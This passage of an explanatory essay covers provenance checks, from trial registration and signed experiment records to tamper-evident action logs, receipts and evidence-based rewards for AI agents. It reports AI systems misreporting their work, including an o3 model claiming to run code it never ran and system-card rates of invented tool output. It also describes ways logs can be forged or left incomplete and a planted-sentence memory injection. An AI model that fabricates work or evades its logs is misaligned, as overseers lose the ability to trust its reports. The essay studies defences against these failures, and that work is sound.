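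Kaplan and Irvin say their study can't show that registration caused the fall. Ordinary heart care improved over these decades, so a new drug had less to add, and the institute became more involved in running the trials. The earlier trials also relied more on measures such as weight, blood pressure and the width of an artery, which are easier to change than the number of deaths, but that difference doesn't seem to explain much of the fall. Among the trials in the paper's tables whose main outcome was death, a heart attack or a similar event, seven of 14 succeeded before 2000 and one of 21 afterwards.

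Studies that compare trials from roughly the same years find much smaller gaps. *Trial registration of abstracts from the American Society of Anesthesiologists Meetings 2010–2016* covers 1,070 conference abstracts, and *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?* covers 169 acupuncture trials.

| Trials | Positive results when registered in advance | Positive results otherwise |
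|---|---|---|
| Large heart trials, before and after 2000 | 8% of 25 | 57% of 30 |
| Anaesthesia abstracts | 67% of 222 | 73% of 848 |
| Acupuncture | 58% of 64 | 51% of 105 |

The differences in the last two rows could easily be due to chance. Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues (2016), in *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates*, measured the size of the benefit instead, using 322 trials. Treatments looked somewhat better in trials without advance registration, with odds ratios about 19% lower (a lower ratio means a larger benefit), but the margin of error just included no difference. Registration probably prevents some exaggerated claims, though far fewer than you would expect from the fall from 57% to 8%.

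Trial registration can't prevent selective reporting if researchers register after they have seen the results. *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* (Blanco, Loder and colleagues, 2026) covers 176 trials that the journal received between 2019 and 2021 without proper advance registration. Researchers had registered 146 of them late, with a median delay of 193 days. Of the 72 authors who answered the submission form's question about registration, 60 wrongly said that they had registered in advance. Journals later published 155 of the trials, 96 of them in journals that claimed to follow the same registration rule as *The BMJ*.

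Researchers can also change the dates in a registry. Holst and Carlisle (2024; a different Carlisle), in *Trials that turn from retrospectively registered to prospectively registered*, examined 11,908 trials that entered ClinicalTrials.gov in 2015. In 235 cases, the researchers had registered late and then moved the trial's start date, so that registration seemed to come first. They made 158 of these changes after the trial was over. Some may be honest corrections, but for the 113 trials with a published paper, no paper mentioned the change. The registry keeps every earlier version, so its records have integrity, but the current page alone will still mislead a reader.

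Strict enforcement of provenance requirements would exclude a lot of research. In *Investigation of trial registration as part of a research integrity assessment*, Pscheidl, Weber and colleagues (2025) applied a registration rule to 188 COVID-19 trials. The rule admitted 58%, excluded 27%, and left 15% in doubt because of missing or inconsistent information. Most large international trials passed, while many smaller ones and many from outside Europe did not.

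### Datasets made to order

Carlisle's method works because inventing detailed data by hand is tedious and people take shortcuts. AI removes much of the tedium. In 2023 three eye specialists asked GPT-4 to invent data showing that one kind of cornea transplant worked better than another, and it produced results for about 300 fictitious patients. Two statisticians who examined the file for *Nature* found that many patients' names didn't match their recorded sex, that eyesight before surgery was unrelated to eyesight afterwards, and that too many ages ended in 7 or 8.

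Anyone who knows about these mistakes can ask a newer model to avoid them, or to run the statisticians' tests and fix any problems that show up. Requesting spreadsheets is therefore probably a weaker filter now than it was in 2019. It should still catch honest errors, and that may become its main use.

Statistical patterns can show that something is wrong with the data, but *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* argues that only an investigation can show whether the cause was fraud or an honest error. An investigator needs records that the trial's authors didn't write, such as hospital notes, the pharmacy's list of doses, or files straight from a laboratory instrument. Someone who invented a trial would need matching entries in several other people's systems. Checking those systems takes far more work than checking a spreadsheet, so journals would probably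 have to limit it to a sample of papers.

### Recording the experiment as it runs

In much of computer science, the source event is a program running on a machine, and another program can record it. Keita and Homan (2026) argue in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* that conferences should require such a record. They print two tables of results, ask readers to pick the real one, and then reveal that both are invented. Reviewers can verify a machine-checked proof, but they cannot verify an accuracy figure just by reading it in a table.

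K-Veritas is a tool designed to ensure "experiment nonrepudiation", meaning that authors cannot later alter or deny what their program produced. Suppose Mei trains an image classifier and wants to report that it is 94.7% accurate.

1. She types the tool's command in front of the one she normally uses to start training. Her own code stays the same.
2. The tool hashes her source files, saves everything the program prints, and measures processor and memory use every second.
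3. When the run ends, the tool reduces all this to a single digest and sends the digest to an outside service, which never sees her data or results.
4. The service signs the digest with a key that Mei never holds.
5. Mei submits the signed report with her paper, and anyone can compare the 94.7% with it.

The tool also notifies the service whenever a run ends, even if it fails, so that the report can include the number of runs. A similar mode records the actions of AI agents, which matters as agents begin to run experiments themselves.

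As with any signed log, the signature protects only what the tool observed.

| What Mei might do | Would the record expose it? |
|---|---|
| Change 91.2% to 94.7% in the paper | Yes |
| Edit the log after the run | Yes |
| Train 20 times and report the best result | Only if she made every run through the tool |
| Write a script that just prints 94.7% | Perhaps, if the hardware did too little work |
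| Alter the operating system so that it misleads the tool | No |
| Let the test answers leak into the training data | No |
| Use a made-up dataset | No |

Choosing the best run can noticeably raise the reported accuracy, even though the figure comes from a genuine run. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, the best of 20 runs will on average be about 0.9 points above the typical run, which may be enough to beat a rival method.

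A script that only prints a number is hardest to distinguish from an honest experiment when the experiment is short. One record in the tool's public registry covers a 1.8-second run in which the tool measured no processor or graphics-chip activity. The tool reported that there was too little data to judge whether the activity was consistent. The experiment was presumably honest, but a script that only printed the same figures could have earned a similar record.

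Leaking test answers is a common and usually honest mistake. Keita and Homan cite a survey by Kapoor and Narayanan that found leakage errors in 294 papers across 17 fields. A signed record of such an experiment would be authentic and complete, but the accuracy figure would still be badly inflated. The record wouldn't reveal a made-up dataset either, because the tool is designed not to inspect the data. The tool can bind a digest of the dataset to the run, which shows that Mei didn't swap files later, but not where the patients or pictures came from.

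Mei would have little extra work to do, which Keita and Homan compare to adding a logging library. Whoever runs the signing service would have more, since they would have to store records, guard the key and submit to audits. Researchers who couldn't use the tool would also be at a disadvantage. In the plan's final phase, probably three to eight years off, conferences would reject papers without a record or give them extra scrutiny. Elsewhere Keita and Homan tell critics that a paper without a record could still be accepted. These two positions are hard to reconcile unless there is an exception route, and firms with secret hardware would already get a lighter version of the rule. In October 2026 the registry held 43 records, so there is little evidence yet of how the system works at scale.

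Conferences could instead put the effort into repeating experiments. At present, missing or broken code often prevents this. Keita and Homan cite a study of nearly 750 machine-learning papers at top security conferences, in which 40% came with code or other materials and only 44% of those worked. If a conference required working code, a reviewer could repeat a two-hour training run on one graphics card without having to trust Mei's record of it. Repeating the run could also reveal that 94.7% was a lucky result. A signed record is more useful when a run costs millions of dollars or depends on private data, because few people could repeat it.

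A record can also stop supporting a claim when someone changes the claim's wording. *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable* (Tiltack, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a claim that somebody approves and then edits, while the evidence, analysis and approval still refer to the old wording. For example, Mei's report might support "94.7% on this test", but an AI writing assistant might later change the sentence to "94.7% in practice". The paper proposes a permit that allows one exact version to be published once and lapses if anyone changes the meaning. Somebody still has to decide whether the evidence supports the wording.

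### References to papers that don't exist

A reference in a scientific paper acts as a small source rule, because it ties a statement to a publication that readers can look up, but language models sometimes invent the publication. In a 2023 test by Walters and Wilder, 55% of the references that GPT-3.5 supplied were fabricated, compared with 18% for GPT-4. Newer models that can search the web should do better, but authors still submit invented references. In January 2026 GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text, reported about 100 of them in some 50 papers accepted after peer review for the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Those papers were around 1% of the ones it scanned.

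The conference replied that wrong references don't necessarily invalidate a paper's content. An experiment can indeed be sound even if the introduction cites a nonexistent paper. But the author evidently didn't check that reference, so a reviewer has good reason to check the rest more carefully. ICLR, another large AI conference, told authors for its 2026 meeting that they were responsible for whatever a language model wrote in their submissions and that serious falsehoods could lead to rejection.

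A program can easily check that references exist by searching a publisher's database for every title before an editor opens the file. Authors who expect this will presumably run the same search first and replace any invented reference with a real one that looks relevant. The reviewer then has to find out whether the real paper supports the sentence that cites it, which is much harder to automate. Tiltack and colleagues cite a study of a related task in which a checker already in commercial use accepted 291 of 302 answers that their sources didn't support. A simpler checker accepted only 41 of them, but it also rejected more of the properly supported answers.

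## What an AI agent's action log can prove

A publisher's database is a good check on references because authors can't edit it. Most AI agents have no equivalent record. The software that runs an agent (its runtime, or harness) also writes the log of the agent's actions, and the company that operates the agent usually controls both. If a customer complains, that log is the company's main evidence.

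Dai and colleagues examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that in every one, only the harness wrote the action log. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. A log written this way can have gaps even when nobody is cheating. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends several in one reply, the harness rejects the reply and prompts the model again, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, 19 of 28 SWE-agent logs in one set of runs lacked calls that the model had made, and nothing in the logs showed a gap. The omissions probably did little harm in themselves, because the harness had rejected those calls, but they would have misled an auditor who wanted to know what the model had tried to do.

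### Building a receipt

Suppose Lena runs an online bicycle shop, and a software company operates an AI agent that handles her customers' complaints. One morning the agent reports, "Order 812 arrived nine days late, so I refunded $40 and emailed the customer." The runtime has logged three tool calls:

| Entry | Tool | Arguments | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up order | 812 | Nine days late | 10:02:14 |
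| 2 | Refund | 812, $40 | Accepted | 10:02:31 |
| 3 | Send email | Customer for 812 | Sent | 10:02:31 |

Models sometimes report actions they never took, and a model can also write text that looks just like a log entry. The runtime can guard against this by adding a keyed code to each entry. ZeroClaw Labs' *Tool Receipts*, the documentation for one agent runtime, describes a simple version:

$$\text{code} = \text{HMAC}(K,\ \text{tool} \,\|\, \text{arguments} \,\|\, \text{result} \,\|\, \text{time})$$

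HMAC is a standard function that combines a secret key, $K$, with the entry and returns a short string. The runtime keeps the key in memory and never shows it to the model. Nobody without the key has a realistic chance of producing the right string for a new entry. To check a receipt, the runtime repeats the calculation and compares the two strings.

If the agent never sent the email, it can't produce a valid receipt for it. If somebody without the key changes the refund from $40 to $400, the keyed code no longer matches the entry. But if somebody deletes entry 2, the codes on entries 1 and 3 are still valid. A hash chain exposes the deletion because each code also covers a digest of the previous entry, so the code on entry 3 fails when entry 2 is missing. *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026) specifies a similar format that uses a digital signature instead of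 a keyed code.

| What goes wrong | Plain entries | With a keyed code | With a chain as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model invents a receipt for a call that never ran | Not detected | Detected | Detected |
| Somebody alters a result | Not detected | Detected | Detected |
| Somebody swaps two calls made in the same second | Not detected | Not detected | Detected |
| Somebody deletes an entry from the middle | Not detected | Not detected | Detected |
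| Somebody deletes the last entry | Not detected | Not detected | Only if an outsider holds the latest digest |
| The runtime never writes an entry | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected |

The table covers tampering by someone who doesn't have the key. The runtime has the key, so the operator could rewrite the log. As with any hash chain, checking the log can't detect an entry that was never written.

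The same key makes and checks a keyed code, so anybody who can check a receipt can forge one. Lena therefore can't check the receipts herself, and ZeroClaw's runtime discards the key whenever it restarts. The receipts can stop a model from misleading its user at the time, but they are useless in a later dispute. With a digital signature, Lena could check old receipts using the public key, though the operator would still decide what to sign.

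Receipts work well for the narrower job of catching a model's mistakes. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) compared them with other methods on 1,800 constructed agent answers, two-thirds of which contained a planted error. The receipt system caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that never ran and 87.6% of wrong counts, such as five emails when the search had found three. Overall, it caught 91% of the errors and raised a false alarm on 4% of the clean answers. A classifier that used only features of the answer caught 68% of the errors, and asking the model twice and comparing the answers caught 45%.

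This is a fairly direct comparison of a source rule with output evaluation, and the source rule does much better. But Basu mostly planted errors that receipts expose well, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary use. The system did less well (82.3%) when the model presented its own inference as fact, partly because the system relied on the model to label its inferences correctly.

Basu's title refers to a more ambitious technique, which uses cryptography to prove that a particular model computed a particular answer. Producing a proof takes minutes per question, and it wouldn't help Lena much, because a model can run correctly and still produce a false sentence.

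### Three places to put the recorder

The runtime is the easiest place to make receipts because it already handles every tool call. If the software company runs it, Lena is protected against the model but has to trust the company for everything else.

*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) proposes running the recorder on the user's own computer. A small trusted program, called a kernel, records each action and enforces limits, while the model and its tools run outside it. The kernel arranges its digests in a tree, so proving that one action is in a log of 10,000 takes 448 bytes, or fourteen digests. It handles about 400 actions a second. Lena could then trust the log, but the software company would have less reason to accept it as evidence against itself, because someone with full control of her computer could rebuild the whole log. Zhang's design doesn't try to prevent that.

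A gateway is a separate program between the agent and its tools. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) describes a version in which the gateway approves or refuses each action. Only one component holds the passwords needed to carry out the action, and it must get a sealed acknowledgement from the recorder before it changes anything. A refund therefore can't go through without a log entry, as long as nobody else has the password.

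Rhodes and Kang prove a limit on how often this arrangement can fail, assuming that the gateway's and recorder's own keys are safe. The chance that a record passes every check although the agent broke one of the rules is at most

$$\text{chance of breaking the cryptography} + \epsilon_{\text{tc}} + \epsilon_{\text{dep}} + \epsilon_{\text{clock}}$$

The first term is practically zero. The others are the chances that an action went unrecorded, that the agent used an undeclared input, and that the recorder's clock went wrong. These chances depend on how carefully a firm protects its passwords and servers, so they can't be derived mathematically. Stronger signatures won't make the log more complete if the firm is careless with its passwords.

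The gateway adds about 2.7 milliseconds to each task. That is a 66% increase for a single quick tool call, from 4.1 to 6.8 milliseconds, and 4.4% for a batch of fifty parallel calls. Lena wouldn't notice the delay, since a language model often takes seconds to decide on a call. The larger burden is organisational, because every tool has to go through the gateway and somebody has to run it. If the software company runs both the agent and the gateway, the same company is still vouching for the log, even though a second program wrote it. The gateway still helps protect against a faulty agent or a careless team.

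Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, gives the job to the service that receives the call, which in Lena's case is the payment company:

1. The agent presents an access token, a signed file that shows it may act for Lena. The token contains her public key.
2. The payment company makes the refund and writes a receipt for it.
3. It encrypts the receipt so that only Lena can read it, and signs it with its own key.
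4. It publishes the result in a public log.
5. Lena later searches the log for receipts that belong to her token, checks the signatures and decrypts them.

Neither the agent nor its operator ever holds the payment company's key, so neither can forge a receipt. Making a receipt takes about 0.45 milliseconds, and checking one takes about 0.28. Figuera didn't measure the time needed to send a receipt to the public log.

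Lena could still miss an action in several ways. An agent that deletes a file on its own computer calls no outside service, so it produces no receipt. The public log might also hold twenty of her receipts but return only ten, and all ten would verify. The main obstacle, though, is that services have little reason to take part. Figuera put adoption in 2026 at zero. Until services take part, Lena can use records that other companies already keep, such as a payment statement or an email provider's delivery log, which may be unsigned but which the agent's operator didn't write.

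| Recorder | Whom Lena has to trust | What it can miss | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's runtime | The operator | Anything the runtime doesn't log | Under 1 ms per call (ZeroClaw Labs); under 15 ms to check a response (Basu) |
| A kernel on her own computer | The kernel and whoever controls the computer | Actions on other computers | Under 1.3 ms per action (Zhang) |
| A gateway | Whoever runs it and holds its passwords | Actions that don't pass through it | About 2.7 ms per task (Rhodes and Kang) |
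| The receiving service | The service | Actions that involve no outside service | 0.45 ms to make a receipt, plus sending it (Figuera) |

Whether a recorder is independent depends on the dispute. The payment company has no stake in whether the agent followed Lena's instructions, so its records are good evidence on that question, but they are poor evidence if Lena says the company charged her twice for the same refund. Shops have the same conflict of interest when they record deliveries to buyers who pay by signed mandate.

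### Checking the log against a second record

Zhao sets out the evidence needed for six claims that firms often make about their agents. Four of them are especially relevant here.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| "Every external action is logged" | A match in both directions between the agent's log and an independent record that every such action must reach | Whether an action bypassed both records |
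| "A person approves every external message" | A separate server's record that a person approved this recipient and content before the agent sent it | What that person understood |
| "The agent follows policy P" | The policy text in force at the time, applied to the two kinds of record above | Whether it obeyed rules about meaning, such as "discloses no identifying information" |
| "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof" | Valid signatures, a digest held by another party, and a second record | Events that no second record covers |

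Suppose the agent's log and the payment company's statement each list 40 refunds for March. The equal totals prove little, since one invented refund and one missing refund would cancel out. Checking each refund in the log against the statement finds any that the payment company never made, and checking each refund on the statement against the log finds any that the log left out.

She also needs details such as the amount and the recipient. An entry that reads only "refund issued" can't show whether the agent kept to a $50 limit. Zhao criticises a current draft standard because its minimum list of fields includes the action but not details such as who received an email.

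A mismatch doesn't always reveal who was responsible. In a case Zhao constructed, a company's mail server shows four emails while the agent's signed log shows three. Employees also use the agent's email account, so the agent may have sent the fourth email without logging it, or an employee may have sent it. Giving the agent its own account would make the sender much easier to identify.

Dai and colleagues tested two-way matching by keeping a second log outside the harness, which recorded everything that passed between harness and model, every program that started, and every file that changed. They then altered some of the harness's own records by removing, changing or adding one item. In 84 runs for which they had fixed the matching rules in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations. It also flagged 15 of the 84 unaltered records, all for real gaps that SWE-agent had left, so it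 raised no false alarms.

The rules need some care. In an earlier batch, the comparison at first flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records, mostly because of one harmless difference between the two logs. After the researchers added more exemptions, it flagged only one. Storage was modest for a test of this kind. The second log had to be slightly larger than the records it checked, and the researchers' version took up 2.78 times as much space.

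The alternative, reading the log and judging whether it looks right, is output evaluation applied to the log, and it worked much worse.

| Reader | Altered records it called altered | Unaltered records it called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Panels of three people | 37% | 10% |

Stronger models would probably be better at detecting omissions, but a careful omission can leave a coherent log with no sign that anything is missing.

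Whoever runs the second log could also falsify it. For the 84 runs, the researchers checked the calls against a third record, the model supplier's own copy of all 708 calls, and every call matched. Many operators could presumably get such a copy from their model supplier, but it would cover only what the model received and sent, not what happened afterwards.

### When nobody can deny what the agent did

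Keita and Homan extend their idea of non-repudiation from experiments to AI agents. The definition starts with a rule $D$ that selects which actions must appear in the log, such as tool calls or changes to files. The log $L$ must then satisfy

$$D(x_k) = 1 \implies \exists\, e_k \in L \text{ that binds } \alpha_k,\ (\iota_k, \omega_k) \text{ and the position of } x_k$$

for every action $x_k$ that took place. Here $e_k$ is the action's entry in the log, $\alpha_k$ is the agent that acted, $\iota_k$ and $\omega_k$ are the inputs and outputs at the time, and the position is the action's place in the order of events. After the session, nobody, including the agent and its operator, may be able to deny or alter any of these without a checker rejecting the log and finding the faulty entry.

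If Lena's log met this standard, the operator couldn't deny that its agent had refunded order 812, misstate the amount, or falsely claim that the agent had looked up the order first. When several agents work together, the log also has to identify which agent acted and which agent had started it.

Signatures and a hash chain can protect the amount and the order of events. To ensure that every refund has an entry, Keita and Homan require each selected action to be logged before it can take effect. Telling an agent to log its own actions isn't enough, because a bug could make it act without writing the entry. Their software, K-Veritas, intercepts each selected tool call and writes the entry before the call runs.

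This works if the agent has no other way to act. On a computer the operator controls, an outsider has to trust that this is so, because an altered operating system can mislead K-Veritas. The definition therefore requires more than a program on the operator's machine can guarantee. *InterSAGE* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that work together, has a similar limit. Its kernel holds the agent's signing key, so anyone denying a signed action has to argue that somebody compromised the kernel.

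The choice of $D$ matters too. If the rule covers refunds but not discount codes, a log can fully satisfy the definition and still omit a $40 discount code that the agent sent to a friend of the operator.

Establishing what the human wanted is harder. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes proof that somebody's key signed an approval from proof that the person intended the action that followed. Suppose Lena signs an instruction to "sort out the complaints about late deliveries". Her signature is good evidence that her key approved those words. The model then decides this means a $40 refund for order 812, a step that leaves no cryptographic record. More signatures wouldn't help, but the operator could ask Lena to confirm each large refund, or give the agent limits precise enough for a program to check.

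### Article 12 and the draft standards

The best-known legal rule on AI logs, Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". It was due to apply from August 2026, but a regulation passed in July postponed it. As Zhao explains, it now applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Lena's complaints agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

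Article 12 requires the system to be able to keep logs, but it doesn't require anyone to reject a claim that has no log entry behind it, so it isn't a provenance requirement in the sense used here. It also doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who must write the log, so an operator could apparently comply with a log that only its own software writes. Two technical standards on AI logging may add detail. In September 2026, the international one, ISO/IEC 24970, was at the final-draft stage, and the European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval.

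FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, added a section on generative AI to its annual report in December 2025. According to Rhodes and Kang, the section covers supervision and record-keeping for agents that carry out tasks on their own.

Several people have also proposed receipt formats through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. These proposals are Internet-Drafts, which individuals can submit and which expire after six months unless someone renews them. Each carries a standard notice that it is inappropriate to cite it except as "work in progress", so following one doesn't make a product compliant with an IETF standard.

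The drafts differ mainly in who signs and what the signature covers:

- xkumakichi (2026), in *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)*, has the agent sign, and whoever gave it the task can sign too. With only the agent's signature, the receipt is just the agent's own claim. A second signature adds little if the other party signs without looking.
- Sahu's signer is a control program that runs beside the agent.
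- Farley (2026), in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, records the decision to allow or refuse a call, and who made it.
- Nelson has the user sign the agent's limits before the agent starts work.
- Toraman (2026), in *SCITT AI-Agent Action Receipts*, treats whether anything physically happened as a separate claim.
- Gomes Marques (2026), in *Compliance Profile of Signed Action Receipts for AI Agents*, matches the fields of a receipt to legal duties, including Article 12.

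Some of these could be used together. Nelson's receipt could show what Lena allowed, and Sahu's could show what the agent then did. But a buyer who hears that a product issues "signed receipts" still needs to ask who holds the key. The drafts acknowledge their limits, and Sahu's warns that its format can't support the claim that a log shows everything the agent did.

Another draft, AIMS, is further along because an IETF working group has adopted it. It covers how agents identify themselves and get permission to act. Its list of fields is the one Zhao criticises. It is still a draft and creates no legal duty.

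### A perfect log of a bad month

Suppose Lena lets the agent refund up to $50 on any late order. The courier's website starts showing the wrong delivery dates, so the agent refunds $40 on each of 600 orders that arrived on time, costing Lena $24,000. Each refund is within the limit, and the agent looked up each order first. The log is complete, every signature is valid, and all 600 refunds match the payment company's statement.

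Rhodes and Kang say their system would certify a case like this. If the rules permit a harmful action, the agent can carry it out and still produce a valid proof. Someone has to check the results to find the problem, perhaps by asking a few customers when their bicycles arrived.

The log becomes very useful once somebody suspects a problem. Dai and colleagues asked three AI models to identify the fault that a coding agent had been working on. The models were right in 74% to 91% of runs when they had the harness's record, but none got above 17% with only the final code. Even an unverified log can therefore make output evaluation much better. But the models also overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, how much of their evidence was confirmed by something other than the agent's own words. An unverified log therefore seems good enough for finding a bug, but not for assigning liability for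 it.

Lena could also read the model's reasoning, the text it writes while deciding what to do. It might show that the agent noticed the odd delivery dates and carried on anyway, which no receipt would record. But the model writes this text itself, so it should be treated as cautiously as the agent's final report. Figuera expects careful operators to keep both the reasoning and the receipts, and to treat a disagreement between them as a warning. If the reasoning mentions one refund and the payment company has a receipt for two, somebody should investigate.

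Unlike these records, a gateway could have stopped the refunds as they happened, because it can refuse an action as well as record it. A limit of $500 a day on total refunds would have blocked the thirteenth refund on the first morning and given Lena a reason to look at the twelve before it.

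## Training and checking AI models by the evidence behind their claims

Just as a gateway can refuse an action that breaks a rule, developers can withhold an AI model's statement unless a record supports it. They can also reward the model during training for claims it can support. Training often rewards only the final answer or the finished code. This practice, called output evaluation, may be one reason models sometimes describe work they never did.

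### Work that never happened

In April 2025 the research group Transluce tested an early version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, and published the results as *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*. The model couldn't run code in these tests but often said it had done so. When a user asked for a random prime number, it gave a long number and described checking it in Python. The number wasn't prime, and when the user pointed this out, the model blamed a copying mistake. In another conversation it claimed to have done a calculation on its own MacBook Pro.

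Transluce suggested that rewarding only correct answers in training might contribute to o3's fabrications, because answering "I can't do that" scores zero while a guess is sometimes right. It also noted that o3 had no access to its reasoning from earlier in a conversation, so when a user asked how it had reached an answer, it produced a made-up account.

Developers now publish rates for this kind of failure in system cards, the safety reports they release with new models. The figures below come from Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, released in September, and an OpenAI card discussed in Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

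| Model and setting | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, everyday use by Anthropic staff | Reported work as done or verified when it wasn't | 16 of 886 uses (1.8%) |
| The same 886 uses | Invented key details it had never observed | 3 (0.3%) |
| Mythos 5, 500 prompts that needed a missing tool | Made up the tool's output | 13% |
| Mythos 5.1, training episodes | Final report clearly contradicted what it had done | 0.18% |
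| GPT-5.6 Sol, coding tasks by OpenAI staff | Anything a user would strongly object to, including made-up research results | 0.25% |

The 13% is high partly because Anthropic built that test from prompts on which an older model, Opus 4.6, had invented output. The 0.18% is low partly because its classifier flags only clear-cut cases. Yang and colleagues found a false or unsupported claim in 37% of coding reports, which is consistent with both figures because their count included much smaller faults. The trend is probably downward, since Opus 4.6 contradicted its own record in 0.59% of episodes on the same training tasks. But progress is uneven. Mythos 5 invented tool output more often than the earlier Opus 4.8, which did so on 5% of the prompts.

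A simple source rule would have caught some of these cases. In one, Claude told an Anthropic employee that a revenue report was "verified end-to-end" when it had run some checks but not the report itself. The report failed as soon as the employee ran it. In another, Claude described a security flaw as established, then later conceded that "we never looked". The session in which it was meant to test for the flaw contained no activity.

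### Rewarding supported claims

In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at the same question. The training software scores each one and adjusts the model so that attempts like the higher-scoring ones become more likely. If the score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a lucky guess gets the same score as a correct answer found through careful research.

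*Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) changes the score for agents that search the web to answer questions with several steps. In simplified form, the reward is

$$R = A \times \big[(1-\alpha) + \alpha G\big]$$

where $A$ is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, $G$ is the share of the necessary facts that the agent found and backed with a correct citation, and $\alpha$ sets how much the evidence counts. With $\alpha$ at 0.3, four attempts at a question that needs four facts would score as follows.

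| Attempt | Reward for the answer alone | Reward with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guess, no facts supported | 1 | 0.70 |
| Correct, two facts supported | 1 | 0.85 |
| Correct, all four supported | 1 | 1.00 |
| Wrong, three facts supported | 0 | 0 |

The answer-only reward gives the first three attempts the same score, but the combined reward pushes the model towards the third. In the paper's experiments, agents trained with the combined reward consistently did better on several search benchmarks than agents trained on answers alone, and relied less on shortcuts. Requiring evidence didn't reduce accuracy there and may have improved it, because an agent that has to establish each fact is less likely to build on a wrong one.

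The guess still gets a reward of 0.70, so this is not a strict provenance requirement. A strict version would give no reward unless all four facts had support. But early in training, almost every attempt at a hard question would score zero, leaving the model very little to learn from.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) trains models by checking their responses against retrieved documents instead of a known answer. The reward is 1 if a checker finds no contradiction between the response and the documents, and 0 otherwise. With Qwen3 models, this cut hallucination rates in long answers by 39.3%. Wrong answers on two sets of short questions fell by 44.4% and 21.7%, partly because the models learned to say that they didn't know. Their performance in mathematics, coding and following instructions didn't suffer.

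That rule penalizes only claims that a document contradicts. A claim with no source can therefore pass, whether it is a true statement that no document mentions or an invented detail too obscure for any document to contradict. A false "I ran the tests" would also pass, because nothing on the web contradicts it. To catch that, the training software has to compare the model's report with its log of tool calls. Anthropic's classifier for self-reports makes this kind of comparison, though the system card presents it as a way to measure the problem, not as a reward.

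### Does the passage support the sentence?

All of this depends on a checker that can determine whether a source supports a claim. Hu and colleagues, whose receipts bind a claim to an exact passage, tested a simple checker that accepts a claim if at least half of its words appear in the passage. If the passage reads "the drug did not reduce deaths", then "the drug did reduce deaths" gets a perfect score because all of its words appear there. The checker accepted all 16 claims designed to exploit this weakness. The receipts did, however, expose all 144 attempts to tamper with the records.

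A better checker, which also looks for conflicts between claim and passage, accepted 7.3% of unsupported claims in a set of 384 pairs, and 9.4% when tested on kinds of error that were new to it. The commercial checker described earlier did far worse, accepting nearly every unsupported answer. An error rate of 7% to 9% may be good enough for reviewing a finished report, but it is more worrying in a training reward, because the model gets thousands of chances to learn which kinds of unsupported claims pass.

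Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, propose measuring reports by AI research agents claim by claim. Two of their four measures are coverage and soundness, which in plain terms are

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{claims with linked evidence}}{\text{all claims}} \qquad \text{soundness} = \frac{\text{links that support their claim}}{\text{all links}}$$

Suppose a report makes 50 claims and gives one citation each for 45 of them, and 27 of those citations support their claims. Its coverage is 90% (45 of 50) and its soundness is 60% (27 of 45). Only 54% of its claims (27 of 50) are supported, but a reader who sees a citation after nearly every sentence would probably guess higher. The other two measures are whether the report shows where sources conflict and how much work it takes to audit.

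These measures target failures that an action log doesn't reveal. Rasheed and colleagues describe a task in which The AI Scientist, an automated research system, was supposed to reduce the computation needed to train a neural network without losing accuracy. Its method raised accuracy but required more computation, and the paper it wrote still claimed "improved training efficiency". The system had run every experiment behind that claim. A second AI reviewing the draft can easily miss the problem, since it often works from the same evidence as the writer and mainly checks that the draft matches that evidence.

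The quality of the records also affects how much an auditor finds. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a test in which AI auditors checked 50 claims from each of three research agents against that agent's own records. One report gave the coverage of some astronomical data as 58.7%, when the true figure was 44.3%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the summary they consulted didn't contain the true figure and only pointed to another file that did.

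### Holding back claims without a record

An agent that keeps notes between conversations can come to treat someone else's claim as something it witnessed itself. For example, it might read a web page containing the planted sentence "the user prefers to share documents publicly", save a summary, and weeks later tell the user, "You asked me to share this." *Stored Is Not Supported* proposes giving every stored item a type, such as an observed event, a report from a named person, an interpretation or a hypothesis. Under this proposal, an item based on unverified text cannot become an observed event or a report, however often the agent summarises it.

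When the agent drafts a statement about itself or its user, a separate program looks for a current record that supports the statement and that the listener is allowed to know about. If it finds none, it sends the draft back for revision or replaces it with a statement about the record's status. The program also traces items to their origins, so three summaries of one email count as one source.

In 24 test cases, this gate released none of the 19 unsafe statements without qualification and let through all five that had proper support. A rule that accepted anything in memory released all 19 unsafe statements, and a rule that checked only for a source label released 18. But the designers wrote the cases by hand and supplied the statements in a structured form, so the tests did not cover the hard step of finding claims in ordinary prose.

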